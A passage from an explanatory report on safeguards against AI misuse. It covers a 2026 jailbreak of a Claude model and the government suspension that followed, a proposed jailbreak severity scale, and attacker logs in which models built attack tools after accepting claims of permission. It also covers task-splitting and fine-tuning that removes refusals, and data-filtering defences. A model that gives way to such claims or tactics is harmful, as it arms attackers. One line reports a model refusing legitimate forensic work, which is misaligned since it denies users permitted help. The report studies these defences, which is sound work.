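The safety margin consists of the low-risk and benign requests that the classifiers block anyway. It guards against both ordinary errors and jailbreaks. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1, dangerous requests score at least 0.7, and the service blocks everything above 0.4. A disguise that lowers scores by 0.2 still leaves dangerous requests at 0.5 or higher, so the service blocks them. The same disguise lowers a harmless debugging request from 0.5 to 0.3, so it gets through. The user has then bypassed the filter, but only to get an answer that the developer would have been happy to give.

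A wider safety margin in a filter's blocking threshold catches better-disguised harmful requests but also blocks more honest users. The margin works only if a disguise can shift a request's score by a limited amount. Under adaptive attacks, filters that had caught most harmful requests have caught few, so no margin is safe against every attacker.

### The suspension and the repair

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In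 *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

The order came after the Amazon researchers reported a bypass. Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which defenders routinely do.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected US organisations. These were more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, and users regained access the next day. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first, to users the government had approved. That order makes sense if officials trusted a list of known users more than a public-facing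 filter.

By then Anthropic had trained the new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the answer may lack the detail an attacker would need. It also reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The 99% figure is evidence of a quick repair, but it covers only one technique and doesn't measure how well the classifier would block the next one.

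If Anthropic was right that the bypass had produced nothing dangerous, the repair subjected honest programmers to more false alarms in routine coding and debugging just to keep attackers from something harmless. It may still have been worthwhile for the company, because it helped end a suspension that had taken Fable away from every user.

### How serious was the bypass?

The administration justified the controls on national security grounds. Bove reports that it feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models. The shared weights make this fear reasonable, because a user who fully defeats Fable's filters has something close to Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. A bypass demonstrated on an easy task might also work on a hard one, and if a government waits for proof of that, the proof may come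 from an actual attack.

Anthropic judged the bypass by what it had produced, which was a list of minor, already known vulnerabilities and one exploit. Other public models could find the same vulnerabilities and write the exploit without any bypass. This is good evidence that the answers in the report were harmless, but less direct evidence about how far the technique could have gone, although Anthropic also found that it exposed no capability unique to Mythos. Before launch, government and private testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

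The company also objected to the standard that the order implied. It argued that if a narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release a new one. AISI's record of universal jailbreaks and the impossibility theorems both support the premise that any model can be bypassed. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust, and expects that someone will eventually find universal jailbreaks.

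If a serious jailbreak will come sooner or later, the public's safety depends on how quickly the developer notices it and what an attacker can do in the meantime. Anthropic sought to make broad jailbreaks hard to develop, monitored for them, and kept customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate. A government could accept this approach and still want to decide for itself whether the remaining risk is tolerable. Anthropic agrees that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the law to set out a transparent process for doing so.

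### Scoring a jailbreak

The two sides had no common way to express how bad a jailbreak was. In response, Anthropic drafted a scale for cyber jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores four things and adds up the results:

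1. Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
2. Breadth: how many different targets or offensive tasks it works on.
3. Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack.
4. Discoverability: how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, the total score sets the minimum level, and an assessor can assign a higher one, for instance if the developer has no quick way to block the technique.

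Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. The flaw became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover it then, when no other tool could, would have scored high. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner already detects Log4Shell. A jailbreak can become less serious as other models improve, even if no one fixes it.

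Under this rule the June bypass would probably have been rated CJS-0, because other models could do everything in the report. The company at the centre of the dispute drafted the scale, and this rating would support its side. The criterion is still sensible, because an attacker gains little by jailbreaking one model to get what another provides without a jailbreak. Outsiders can also check part of the score by running the same task on other models. It is harder to judge what a technique could unlock beyond the examples in a report, and the developer knows much more about that than anyone else. The floor doesn't prevent a lenient assessor from scoring the four criteria too low.

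Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposal with CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. Neither the four criteria nor the total score measures the burden a repair places on ordinary users, which mattered a good deal in June.

### Loosening the filters

After July, Anthropic spent most of its published effort on reducing false alarms.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Reported effect |
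|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Retrained biology classifier for Fable 5 | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | 60% fewer cybersecurity false positives |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 |

The biology filter needed the most loosening, because Fable launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic had found that the model could give someone trying to make a weapon help that was not available anywhere else, and that person's questions are hard to tell from a researcher's. For example, making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on snake venom. So Anthropic kept biology blocked at first and released the model for other uses.

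The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* reports that users noticed harmless requests tripping the filter and some sessions stopping in the middle of a task. A fallback can evidently be more disruptive than a slightly worse answer, particularly when an agent is hours into a job.

For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, then retrained the classifier. This taught it to distinguish harmless requests from dangerous ones more precisely, so Anthropic could hope to reduce false alarms without letting through a larger number of dangerous requests. People can now ask Fable about lab results, symptoms or schoolwork with far fewer interruptions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so professional biologists need some form of trusted access to use Fable's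 full abilities.

Fable 5.1 did something similar for cybersecurity. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* gives the company's figure of 60% fewer false positives. Part of the change was a new policy that lets anyone use the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, which are often all an attacker has. So within three months of the suspension, Anthropic had decided to allow much of what the Amazon researchers had needed a bypass to get.

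The filter still seems to block dangerous requests. Anthropic reports that its classifiers fired so consistently on tests of cyber capability that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8, the fallback model that handled the blocked requests. Fable 5.1 was about as hard to break as Fable 5 for an automated attacker that had 400 calls per task and could rewind and try again after each block. Gray Swan's attacker got useful information on 2 of 200 harmful or dual-use questions.

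Another outside team, from Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and 6,500 requests trying to get working exploits for known vulnerabilities, but never got one from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, the team split the job into requests that the policy allows. Four of these sessions produced an exploit, after a weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do as well without Fable's help. If so, Fable added little. The test also shows a familiar limit of judging each request by itself, since the classifiers blocked requests that stated the overall objective but allowed the smaller requests that made it up.

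The model's own refusals did not improve when the filters did. With the production safeguards off and no system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.7% of clearly harmful requests, compared with 96.9% for Fable 5. Anthropic's system prompt on Claude.ai raised both rates to about 99.5%.

Fable 5.2 again greatly reduced blocks, by 55% overall compared with Fable 5.1. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that they fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. If those two subjects account for all the blocks, about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity. As the base-rate arithmetic would suggest, biology is the rarer subject and the easier one to isolate.

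Fable 5.1 kept Fable 5's biology safeguards, so the August and November figures can be combined. If traffic stayed similar, biology fallbacks fell to 0.15 × 0.6 = 9% of their launch level. The drop is impressive, but the filter had plenty of room to improve because it blocked nearly everything at first.

### OpenAI's biology monitor

The first stage of OpenAI's two-stage biology monitor for GPT-6 Astra only selects conversations for the safety reasoner and blocks nothing, so users never notice how broad it is. Anthropic's biology filter for Fable, by contrast, came close to blocking on topic alone at launch, so it could block students asking about cells. Anthropic's August rewrite moved the filter towards the kind of judgement that OpenAI leaves to its second stage.

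After a flag, OpenAI's reasoner blocks the response, while Anthropic's users get an answer from Opus 5. A false alarm is therefore worse for an OpenAI user, so OpenAI has a stronger reason to be sure before it acts.

The companies' published figures aren't enough to determine which arrangement works better. Astra refused 2.2% of the harmless biology requests in a chosen set of prompts, while Anthropic reported an 85% drop in fallbacks without disclosing the starting number. To compare the systems, an outsider would need both companies' error rates on the same harmless questions and the share of attacks that each system misses.

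### What a fall in blocks can hide

Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1. The fall in blocks can't confirm this, because almost all blocks are false alarms. Suppose an update cuts the 500 false alarms in the example at the start of this section to 225. Total blocks fall by 54.0% if the filter still catches 9 of the 10 harmful requests, and by 54.8% if it catches only 5. The filter misses five times as many attacks in the second case, but the total number of blocks is almost the same. Measuring the misses requires testing the filter on requests already known to be attacks, such as those from red-team tests.

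Company records also omit successful attacks that nobody detected. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas including cyber attacks and biological misuse. The cases show that monitoring can catch real attackers. But the report leaves out operations that Anthropic never noticed, so readers can't use it to work out what share monitoring catches.

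The Fable suspension is also a single case. It shows that a developer can retrain a filter in under three weeks when its best product is offline and a government is waiting. Repairs may be slower when there is less pressure, or when the technique exploits something a classifier can't easily learn. We can't know whether an attacker would have used the bypass for harm if Anthropic had left it open.

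### What attackers' own logs contain

AI coding tools store the user's prompts on the machine that runs them, and some criminals accidentally exposed those files online. Cisco's security research group, Talos, collected many of them. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, which Talos published in August 2026, found that safeguards had given little protection across a range of models and platforms. In most cases the user claimed to have permission, and the model complied. Other users claimed to own the target, described the work as a competition or a bug bounty, or spread it over several sessions. The researchers found no sophisticated encoding.

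In one case, a user with little programming knowledge asked for a tool to flood a network with traffic, supposedly to test their own defences. The model asked about the targets, accepted the explanation and built the tool. It began to object when the conversation revealed that nearly 2,000 Android televisions were involved, but the user already had working software. In another case, a model warned that a bulk email project was close to phishing. It withdrew its objection after the user claimed that the addresses belonged to former members of their own website, even though the dataset names pointed to other companies.

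Better training could help with the second case, because the conversation contained evidence against the claim, and a model can learn to weigh a user's story against everything else it has read. Anthropic's tests suggest that progress is uneven, since the model behind Fable 5.1 was somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. A narrow classifier might not have helped either. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers, for instance, don't cover fraud and scams, which other safeguards have to handle.

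A model often can't tell from the conversation whether a user's claim is true. A professional tester and a criminal may send the same words, in which case the model can't help the tester without also helping the criminal. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) quotes Nick Biasini of Cisco Talos, who had hoped for more protection but thought the models were "in a tough spot" because they must support people who do this work legally. Cisco has also complained about models refusing legitimate work. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* describes a commercial model refusing to analyse forensic data for the AI company Hugging Face during a breach in July 2026.

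These cases mainly require checking who is asking. A strict filter can ignore claims of permission, as Fable's does for high-risk work, but the service then needs another way to recognise real testers if it is to serve them. Anthropic does this through a verification programme for security professionals. Attackers can still get past verification by using a stolen account, and some of those in Cisco's logs appeared to be using stolen business accounts.

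To detect an attack spread over many sessions, a service needs to keep a record of each account's alarms. Suppose it reviews any account with at least two alarms in 20 requests, and that alarms are independent. An honest user with a 0.05% chance of a false alarm per request has about a one in 21,000 chance of a review. An attacker who splits a job into 20 innocent-looking requests, each with a 20% chance of an alarm, has a 93% chance. Real false alarms aren't independent, so a penetration tester could trigger reviews every week, which is another reason to verify such users in advance.

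Connecting suspicious sessions requires stored data, and some customers object to that storage. Anthropic admits that Fable's 30-day retention has strained its relations with customers. ITPro reports that Anthropic plans to let businesses keep the data in cloud storage they control. Anthropic's ability to connect sessions will then depend on what data its monitoring can still access.

We can't tell from Cisco's logs how often safeguards fail. Researchers found the logs because the attackers were careless, so more careful attackers are probably missing, and people who gave up after a refusal may have left little worth collecting. The analysis also doesn't give success rates by model or test any particular filter. It is much stronger evidence that simple claims get past safeguards on real services than that all safeguards are useless. The attackers were also limited by their own skill, as experienced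 ones built impressive systems for finding new vulnerabilities while novices struggled to get beyond basic tools.

Some novices still did real damage. Axios reports that one French-speaking attacker, whom Cisco judged to be a novice or intermediate developer, used AI to build a system that scanned 9,180 computers and took credentials and source code from 54 of them. Refusals did not always stop attackers either. When a model with safeguards refused one attacker's request, the attacker switched to an uncensored version, which completed the task.

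## Evidence from attackers who can change the weights

Uncensored models like the one that attacker switched to are usually open-weight models that someone has retrained to stop refusing. People who attack a hosted service normally control only their prompts, but an attacker who can also change the weights can remove some defences altogether. Which defences they can remove depends on how the developer offers the model.

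| How attackers reach the model | What they can remove | What the provider keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts to a hosted service | Nothing, so they have to get past every layer | Trained refusals, filters, account reviews, and the power to repair or withdraw the model |
| Fine-tuning through a hosted service | Trained refusals, at least in part | Filters, account reviews, checks on the training data, and the power to withdraw the model |
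| Downloaded weights | Trained refusals, filters and all monitoring | No control over existing copies |

### Fine-tuning on a hosted service

Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own examples, which changes the weights even though the customer never receives them. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reports that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, made it comply with nearly any harmful instruction. Harmless training sets also weakened its refusals, though less.

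This is hard to prevent because fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals. Even a provider that caught every harmful example would end up with some customised models that refuse less than the original. GPT-3.5 Turbo is long out of date, and the result doesn't show how well providers' current checks work, but a provider that sells fine-tuning can't rely on refusals alone.

Text filters keep working after fine-tuning, though activation probes may need refitting. Fine-tuning also makes Ball and colleagues' filtering theorem more relevant, because a customer who chooses the training data might have a reason to train the model to do the hidden decoding that the theorem requires.

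### What remains after release

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up its controls outside the model, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* pointed out in July 2026. The only safeguards that come with the download are the trained refusals, which attackers can often remove easily.

Attackers may not even need to change the weights. AISI's testers got past the occasional refusals of DeepSeek V4-Pro, a leading Chinese model, by asking again a few times. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested another Chinese model in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. It refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even when they were combined with a public jailbreak, but it never refused any of ten tasks that involved writing exploits.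 The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI also got no refusals from GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks. The model's refusals seem to depend heavily on malicious wording. CAISI tested only prompts and notes that its results are a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model.

### Training a model to resist retraining

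Tamper-resistant training tries to make a model's safeguards survive fine-tuning. One version extends adversarial training. The inner step retrains a copy of the model as an attacker would, and the outer step adjusts the original weights so that the retrained copy stays safe:

min over θ of [ average over a in A of L_harm(a(θ)) + λ × L_keep(θ) ]

Here θ is the original weights, A is a set of simulated attacks, and a(θ) is the weights after attack a. L_harm is high if the retrained copy does what the developer wanted to prevent. L_keep is high if the original model has lost ordinary abilities, and λ sets how much L_keep counts. The developer has to simulate many attacks, so each must be short. A real attacker needs to succeed only once and can train for much longer.

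Unlearning methods instead try to disrupt the model's internal representation of a subject. Circuit breaking can work this way. Another method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's activations on dangerous text towards a random direction.

Defences added in post-training have not held up well against attackers who can change the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier work and found that several hundred steps of fine-tuning (updates to the weights) or fewer could consistently undo existing defences. In the paper's own tests, fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text was enough to make circuit breaking ineffective. The likely reason is that post-training leaves much of the harmful knowledge in the model, so a little more training makes it accessible again.

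### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed text related to biological threats from the training data, then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They first scanned each document for terms from a blocklist, and more than 90% of documents passed without further checks. The strictest version of the filter dropped the rest. A milder version used a small classifier to review flagged documents in the last stage of training, and kept about half of them. The classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

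The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times what the post-training defences withstood. Fine-tuning on harmless text did not bring the knowledge back. The researchers found no loss of ability outside biology on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. But the models were weaker than other open models of their size, and the tests of dangerous knowledge used multiple-choice questions about relatively harmless proxies.

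The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost around $100 at $3 per chip per hour. Computation is therefore hardly an obstacle, but O'Brien and colleagues think good training data may be one. The research dataset they used, along with its tests, reportedly cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble. If they are right, data filtering protects much better against a novice than against a state laboratory with its own experts and documents.

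Filtering training data also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, while a willingness to help with harm can emerge without any particular documents. Hacking ability may also be hard to filter out, since much of it comes from ordinary programming.

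The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes data filtering as promising for open-weight models, but warns of high costs, filtering errors and damage to data quality. A useful document may contain a dangerous paragraph, and removing the whole document also removes the useful text.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology. A classifier marked medical tokens, and the researchers replaced them with a placeholder that the model did not learn to predict. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, was no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored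 near chance on two medical exams and lost a little ability in biology, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. Restoring its medical ability took 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as undoing RMU.

Rathi and Radford found that token filtering made it easier to train a model to refuse medical questions. This was not guaranteed, since a model that knows nothing about a subject might be unable to recognise requests it should refuse. After some refusal training, the token-filtered model refused new medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model did worse, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Token filtering and refusal training can therefore work together, at least when the developer wants to refuse a whole subject. Finer rules would be harder to teach, because the filtered models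 were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further by training the model against the unwanted knowledge. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, then occasionally used some of them in a reversed training step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. In a model with about 1 billion weights, an attacker had to fine-tune on 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to restore the performance of an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after document filtering alone. General performance barely changed, though performance on biology fell somewhat more than it did with filtering alone. But 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the model's original training data, and fine-tuning eventually undid every method in the study.

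### Putting the knowledge where a developer can remove it

Filters inevitably miss some dangerous text, and a model can learn from what they miss. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to confine the knowledge to a small part of the network that the developer deletes after training. Their method, selective gradient masking, treats three kinds of text differently:

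1. Text labelled as dangerous updates only the reserved part of the network.
2. Text labelled as safe trains the rest, with the reserved part switched off.
3. Text with no reliable label can update everything.

Once the reserved part begins to specialise, unlabelled dangerous text tends to update it too. The researchers tested this by trying to remove Spanish from a small model trained on English and Spanish stories. When they left 20% of the Spanish (144 million tokens) unlabelled, the finished model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 1 million Spanish tokens.

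They also removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. Restoring the knowledge took 350 steps of fine-tuning, compared with 50 for RMU. Confining the knowledge was no more durable than strict data filtering, which also lasted 350 steps, but the model retained more from neighbouring subjects such as medicine and chemistry, which the strict filter had removed entirely. The method reduced general performance by about as much as training with 5% less computation would.

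A developer could offer the complete version to vetted users and the reduced version to everyone else. This would be a stronger separation than the one between Fable and Mythos, because a jailbreak of the reduced version couldn't recover knowledge the developer had deleted.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts the idea to mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. The method starts with a model that already has the dangerous knowledge. Further training on dangerous text updates only a set of removable experts, while training on general text updates only the original experts, with the removable ones switched off. This is meant to make the dangerous knowledge in the original experts decay. The shared parts of the network stay frozen, so this training cannot erase any dangerous knowledge stored there.

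It is hard to compare across studies how much retraining these defences resist. Fine-tuning undid document filtering after 0.1 million tokens in Glarou and Jaggi's largest model and after 85 to 92 million in Shilov and colleagues' tests, while O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted about 300 million. Glarou and Jaggi chose the settings that broke each model fastest, and counted a defence as broken once the model predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered model did. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer questions, an ability that may take more training to restore. *TamperBench* (2026) calls these differences in attacks and measures a crisis for the field. It introduces a common set of tests and applies them to 21 open-weight models with nine attacks. Until developers use shared tests like these, comparisons within one study are much more reliable than absolute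 token counts.

### Supplying the missing knowledge

A model can use information it never learned if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and gave the models a paper's abstract containing the answer to each. The models trained on filtered data did well on this test. Adding circuit breaking made them resist answering even when given the abstract, but no defence held when the models were fine-tuned and also given the abstract. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to have the same weakness.

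An attacker can also connect an open-weight model to a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find dangerous information by searching doesn't need the model. This argument is most convincing when one document contains the whole answer. If the attacker has to combine many papers and notice which steps are missing, a capable model could still help a great deal.

How well removing knowledge from a model protects against misuse depends heavily on whether the model can still find that knowledge with search tools. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that human experts find answers in their own field more effectively than other people do. The same may be true of models, in which case removing knowledge would also make them worse at finding it. The paper's authors know of no direct test of this in large models, and of no safeguard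 against search tools that also survives tampering.

The same weakness can be useful for a hosted model. A provider could leave dual-use knowledge out of the weights and keep it in a separate database that it opens only to trusted users. A jailbreak of the model alone would then not reveal that knowledge.

### When attackers have a substitute

Filters on a closed service prevent little harm if an attacker can get equally good help from an open-weight model. As with fallback, the filters prevent at most the difference in harm between the two models, but here the attacker chooses the second model. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (June 2026), Uren argued that open-weight models had closed the gap with the leading closed ones.

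CAISI's results suggest that this was premature. On a test of writing exploits, GLM-5.2 achieved 21% of the possible results, compared with 38% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 57% for Mythos Preview, so restricting Mythos Preview still kept substantial abilities from attackers. Uren's argument is much stronger for tasks that GLM-5.2 could already do.

The range of those tasks is growing. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, describes an October 2026 test in which the newer GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each. Using a substitute can also be cheap. AISI estimates that one long simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek didn't get as far as the Claude models.

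AISI replies to the argument from substitutes that the gap gives defenders time to find and fix weaknesses with the strongest closed models before attackers have similar abilities without safeguards. Raschka (2026) made the most recent estimate of the overall gap in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by looking up when a public closed model first matched the score of today's best open-weight model.

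| Measurement | Ability | How far open-weight models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | About 3 months |

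In Raschka's comparison, the leading model is China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, is 177 days behind. AISI had measured a cyber gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so by its tests the gap narrowed. Epoch AI's October figure comes from different tests, so it can't show whether the gap has since widened.

Public tests may understate how far open-weight models are behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Defenders with early access to those models would have more time than the table suggests.

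How much defenders gain from the gap between closed and open-weight models depends on how quickly they can fix the flaws that a new closed model can find. If the gap is six months and the fixes take two, defenders finish four months before attackers get an open-weight model that can find the same flaws. If the fixes take a year, attackers have six months to exploit those flaws. The gap starts again with each more capable closed model, so filters can keep blocking misuse of the newest abilities even as older ones become freely available.

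Open-weight developers can affect how long this protection lasts in a particular subject. If they all kept dangerous biology out of their training data, their models might lag much further behind in that subject than in general ability. But attackers need only one good substitute, so a single leading developer that left the material in could close most of that gap.

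## What biosecurity practice shows

In the 1970s biologists faced a similar choice between making a dangerous thing safer and building barriers around it. They had learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, usually *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Nobody knew whether a bacterium carrying genes from, say, a tumour virus could escape and make people ill. Researchers paused some of the experiments and met in February 1975 at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume.

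They agreed that most of the work should go ahead behind two kinds of barrier. Physical containment keeps the organism inside the laboratory. Biological containment weakens the organism so that it can't survive or pass on its DNA if it gets out. Physical containment resembles a system-level filter, and biological containment resembles model-level training. The copying test has the same result here, because a weakened bacterium stays weak after someone carries it out of the building.

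### Grading and trading the two barriers

In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that graded both kinds of containment.

| Physical containment | Biological containment |
|---|---|
| P1: an ordinary laboratory with good working habits | EK1: K-12, a standard laboratory strain that survives poorly in the gut |
| P2: restricted entry during experiments | EK2: a strain weakened so that fewer than one cell in 100 million should survive outside or pass on the DNA |
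| P3: controlled air flow and safety cabinets | EK3: an EK2 strain whose weakness animal tests have confirmed |
| P4: an isolated facility with airlocks and sealed cabinets | |

Researchers could trade physical containment (P) for biological containment (EK). To copy random fragments of primate DNA, they needed either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2. Suppose a laboratory accidentally releases a million cells a year and one in 100 million survives. On average, one cell would survive per century. A laboratory that releases a hundredth as many cells could use a strain 100 times as likely to survive and get the same result.

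Multiplying the two barriers' failure rates to estimate how often both fail is safer in biosecurity than it is for jailbreaks. The biosecurity barriers fail for unrelated reasons, since a torn glove doesn't restore a bacterium's missing genes, whereas refusals and filters sometimes miss the same prompts. The guidelines also dealt with accidents, while people attempting jailbreaks can learn from a failed attempt and try again.

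The first EK2 strain, χ1776, needed special nutrients and was sensitive to bile. It also grew slowly and was awkward to work with, so biological containment had side effects too. When the feared harms didn't appear, the NIH relaxed its rules, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments with ordinary K-12. Researchers largely gave up χ1776. Physical containment lasted, and today's four biosafety levels closely resemble P1 to P4.

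Biological containment declined mainly because the danger turned out to be smaller than people had feared, and researchers no longer had a reason to put up with a difficult strain. Its decline therefore doesn't prove that outer barriers are better. But physical containment has a lasting advantage because it also works when researchers can't weaken the organism, such as when they need a deadly virus to study what makes it deadly.

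### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories now order much of their DNA from companies that make it to a specified sequence. An attacker who has trouble obtaining a pathogen might order its DNA instead. *Random adversarial threshold search*, a study of screening methods, describes a mass murderer with training in virology who tried and failed to get samples of Ebola in 1992. In 2002, researchers made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace how private groups responded in the mid-2000s with screening software that companies could use voluntarily.

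The software works as an input filter. It compares each order with a database of "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and flags close matches. The company also checks the customer. According to *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*, recent US, British, international and industry standards agree that the company should verify every customer's identity. If an order contains a sequence of concern, the company should also verify that the customer is legitimate and has a legitimate use for the sequence.

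Companies need to check both the sequence and the customer. Vaccine developers need DNA from dangerous pathogens, so a company that checked only the sequence would have to either refuse them or sell that DNA to anyone. If it checked only the customer, it could miss a dangerous order from someone at a respected university. Under these standards the customer check is only partly independent of the sequence check, although *Beyond sequence similarity* describes it as an independent safeguard. Companies do the stricter customer check only after the software flags a sequence, so an order that the software misses gets only the identity check. Similarly, in a cascade of classifiers, a jailbreak that the first classifier misses never reaches the later ones.

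Simple screening tools often raise false alarms. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a test of BLAST, the leading program for finding similar sequences, in which an average of 34% of results wrongly indicated a pathogen or toxin. Some tools flag harmless genes because they come from a regulated organism, much as a crude classifier blocks harmless questions because they are about biology.

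Specialised tools do better. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sent developers a set of sequences without telling them which were of concern. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* reports that every tool caught more than 95% of the sequences of concern and had an accuracy above 97%. Even so, if a tool wrongly flagged 3% of harmless orders, a company with 100,000 orders a year would needlessly review about 3,000 of them.

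A DNA company has more time for such reviews than a chatbot does, since customers expect to wait days for delivery. It can also spend more on each order. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites an estimate of £0.95 per order for checking the legitimacy of customers who buy gene-length DNA. But the paper also names cost as a major barrier to wider screening, presumably because companies that screen have to compete with companies that don't.

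### Testing the filter with redesigned proteins

In October 2023, Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft began a test that was closer to an adaptive attack than NIST's static test. They published the results with ten co-authors in *Science* two years later. Screening software recognises dangerous proteins mainly by their resemblance to known ones, and people can use AI design tools to reduce that resemblance while trying to preserve the protein's function.

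The researchers started with 72 proteins. Four members of the team explain in Microsoft Research's podcast *Ideas* (2025) that 62 were toxins and ten came from viruses. The team used open-source design tools to generate more than 70,000 variants, then ran them through four screening tools. They made none of the variants in a laboratory, and relied on predicted structures to estimate which ones would probably still work.

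The tools' original performance varied widely. Schneier's *The AI-Designed Bioweapon Arms Race* reports that two did fairly well, one had mixed results and one let most variants through. Ticong's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (2025) reports that one tool flagged only about 23%. After software updates, the tools averaged 72%, though *Red-teaming as an imperative* gives a figure of 97%.

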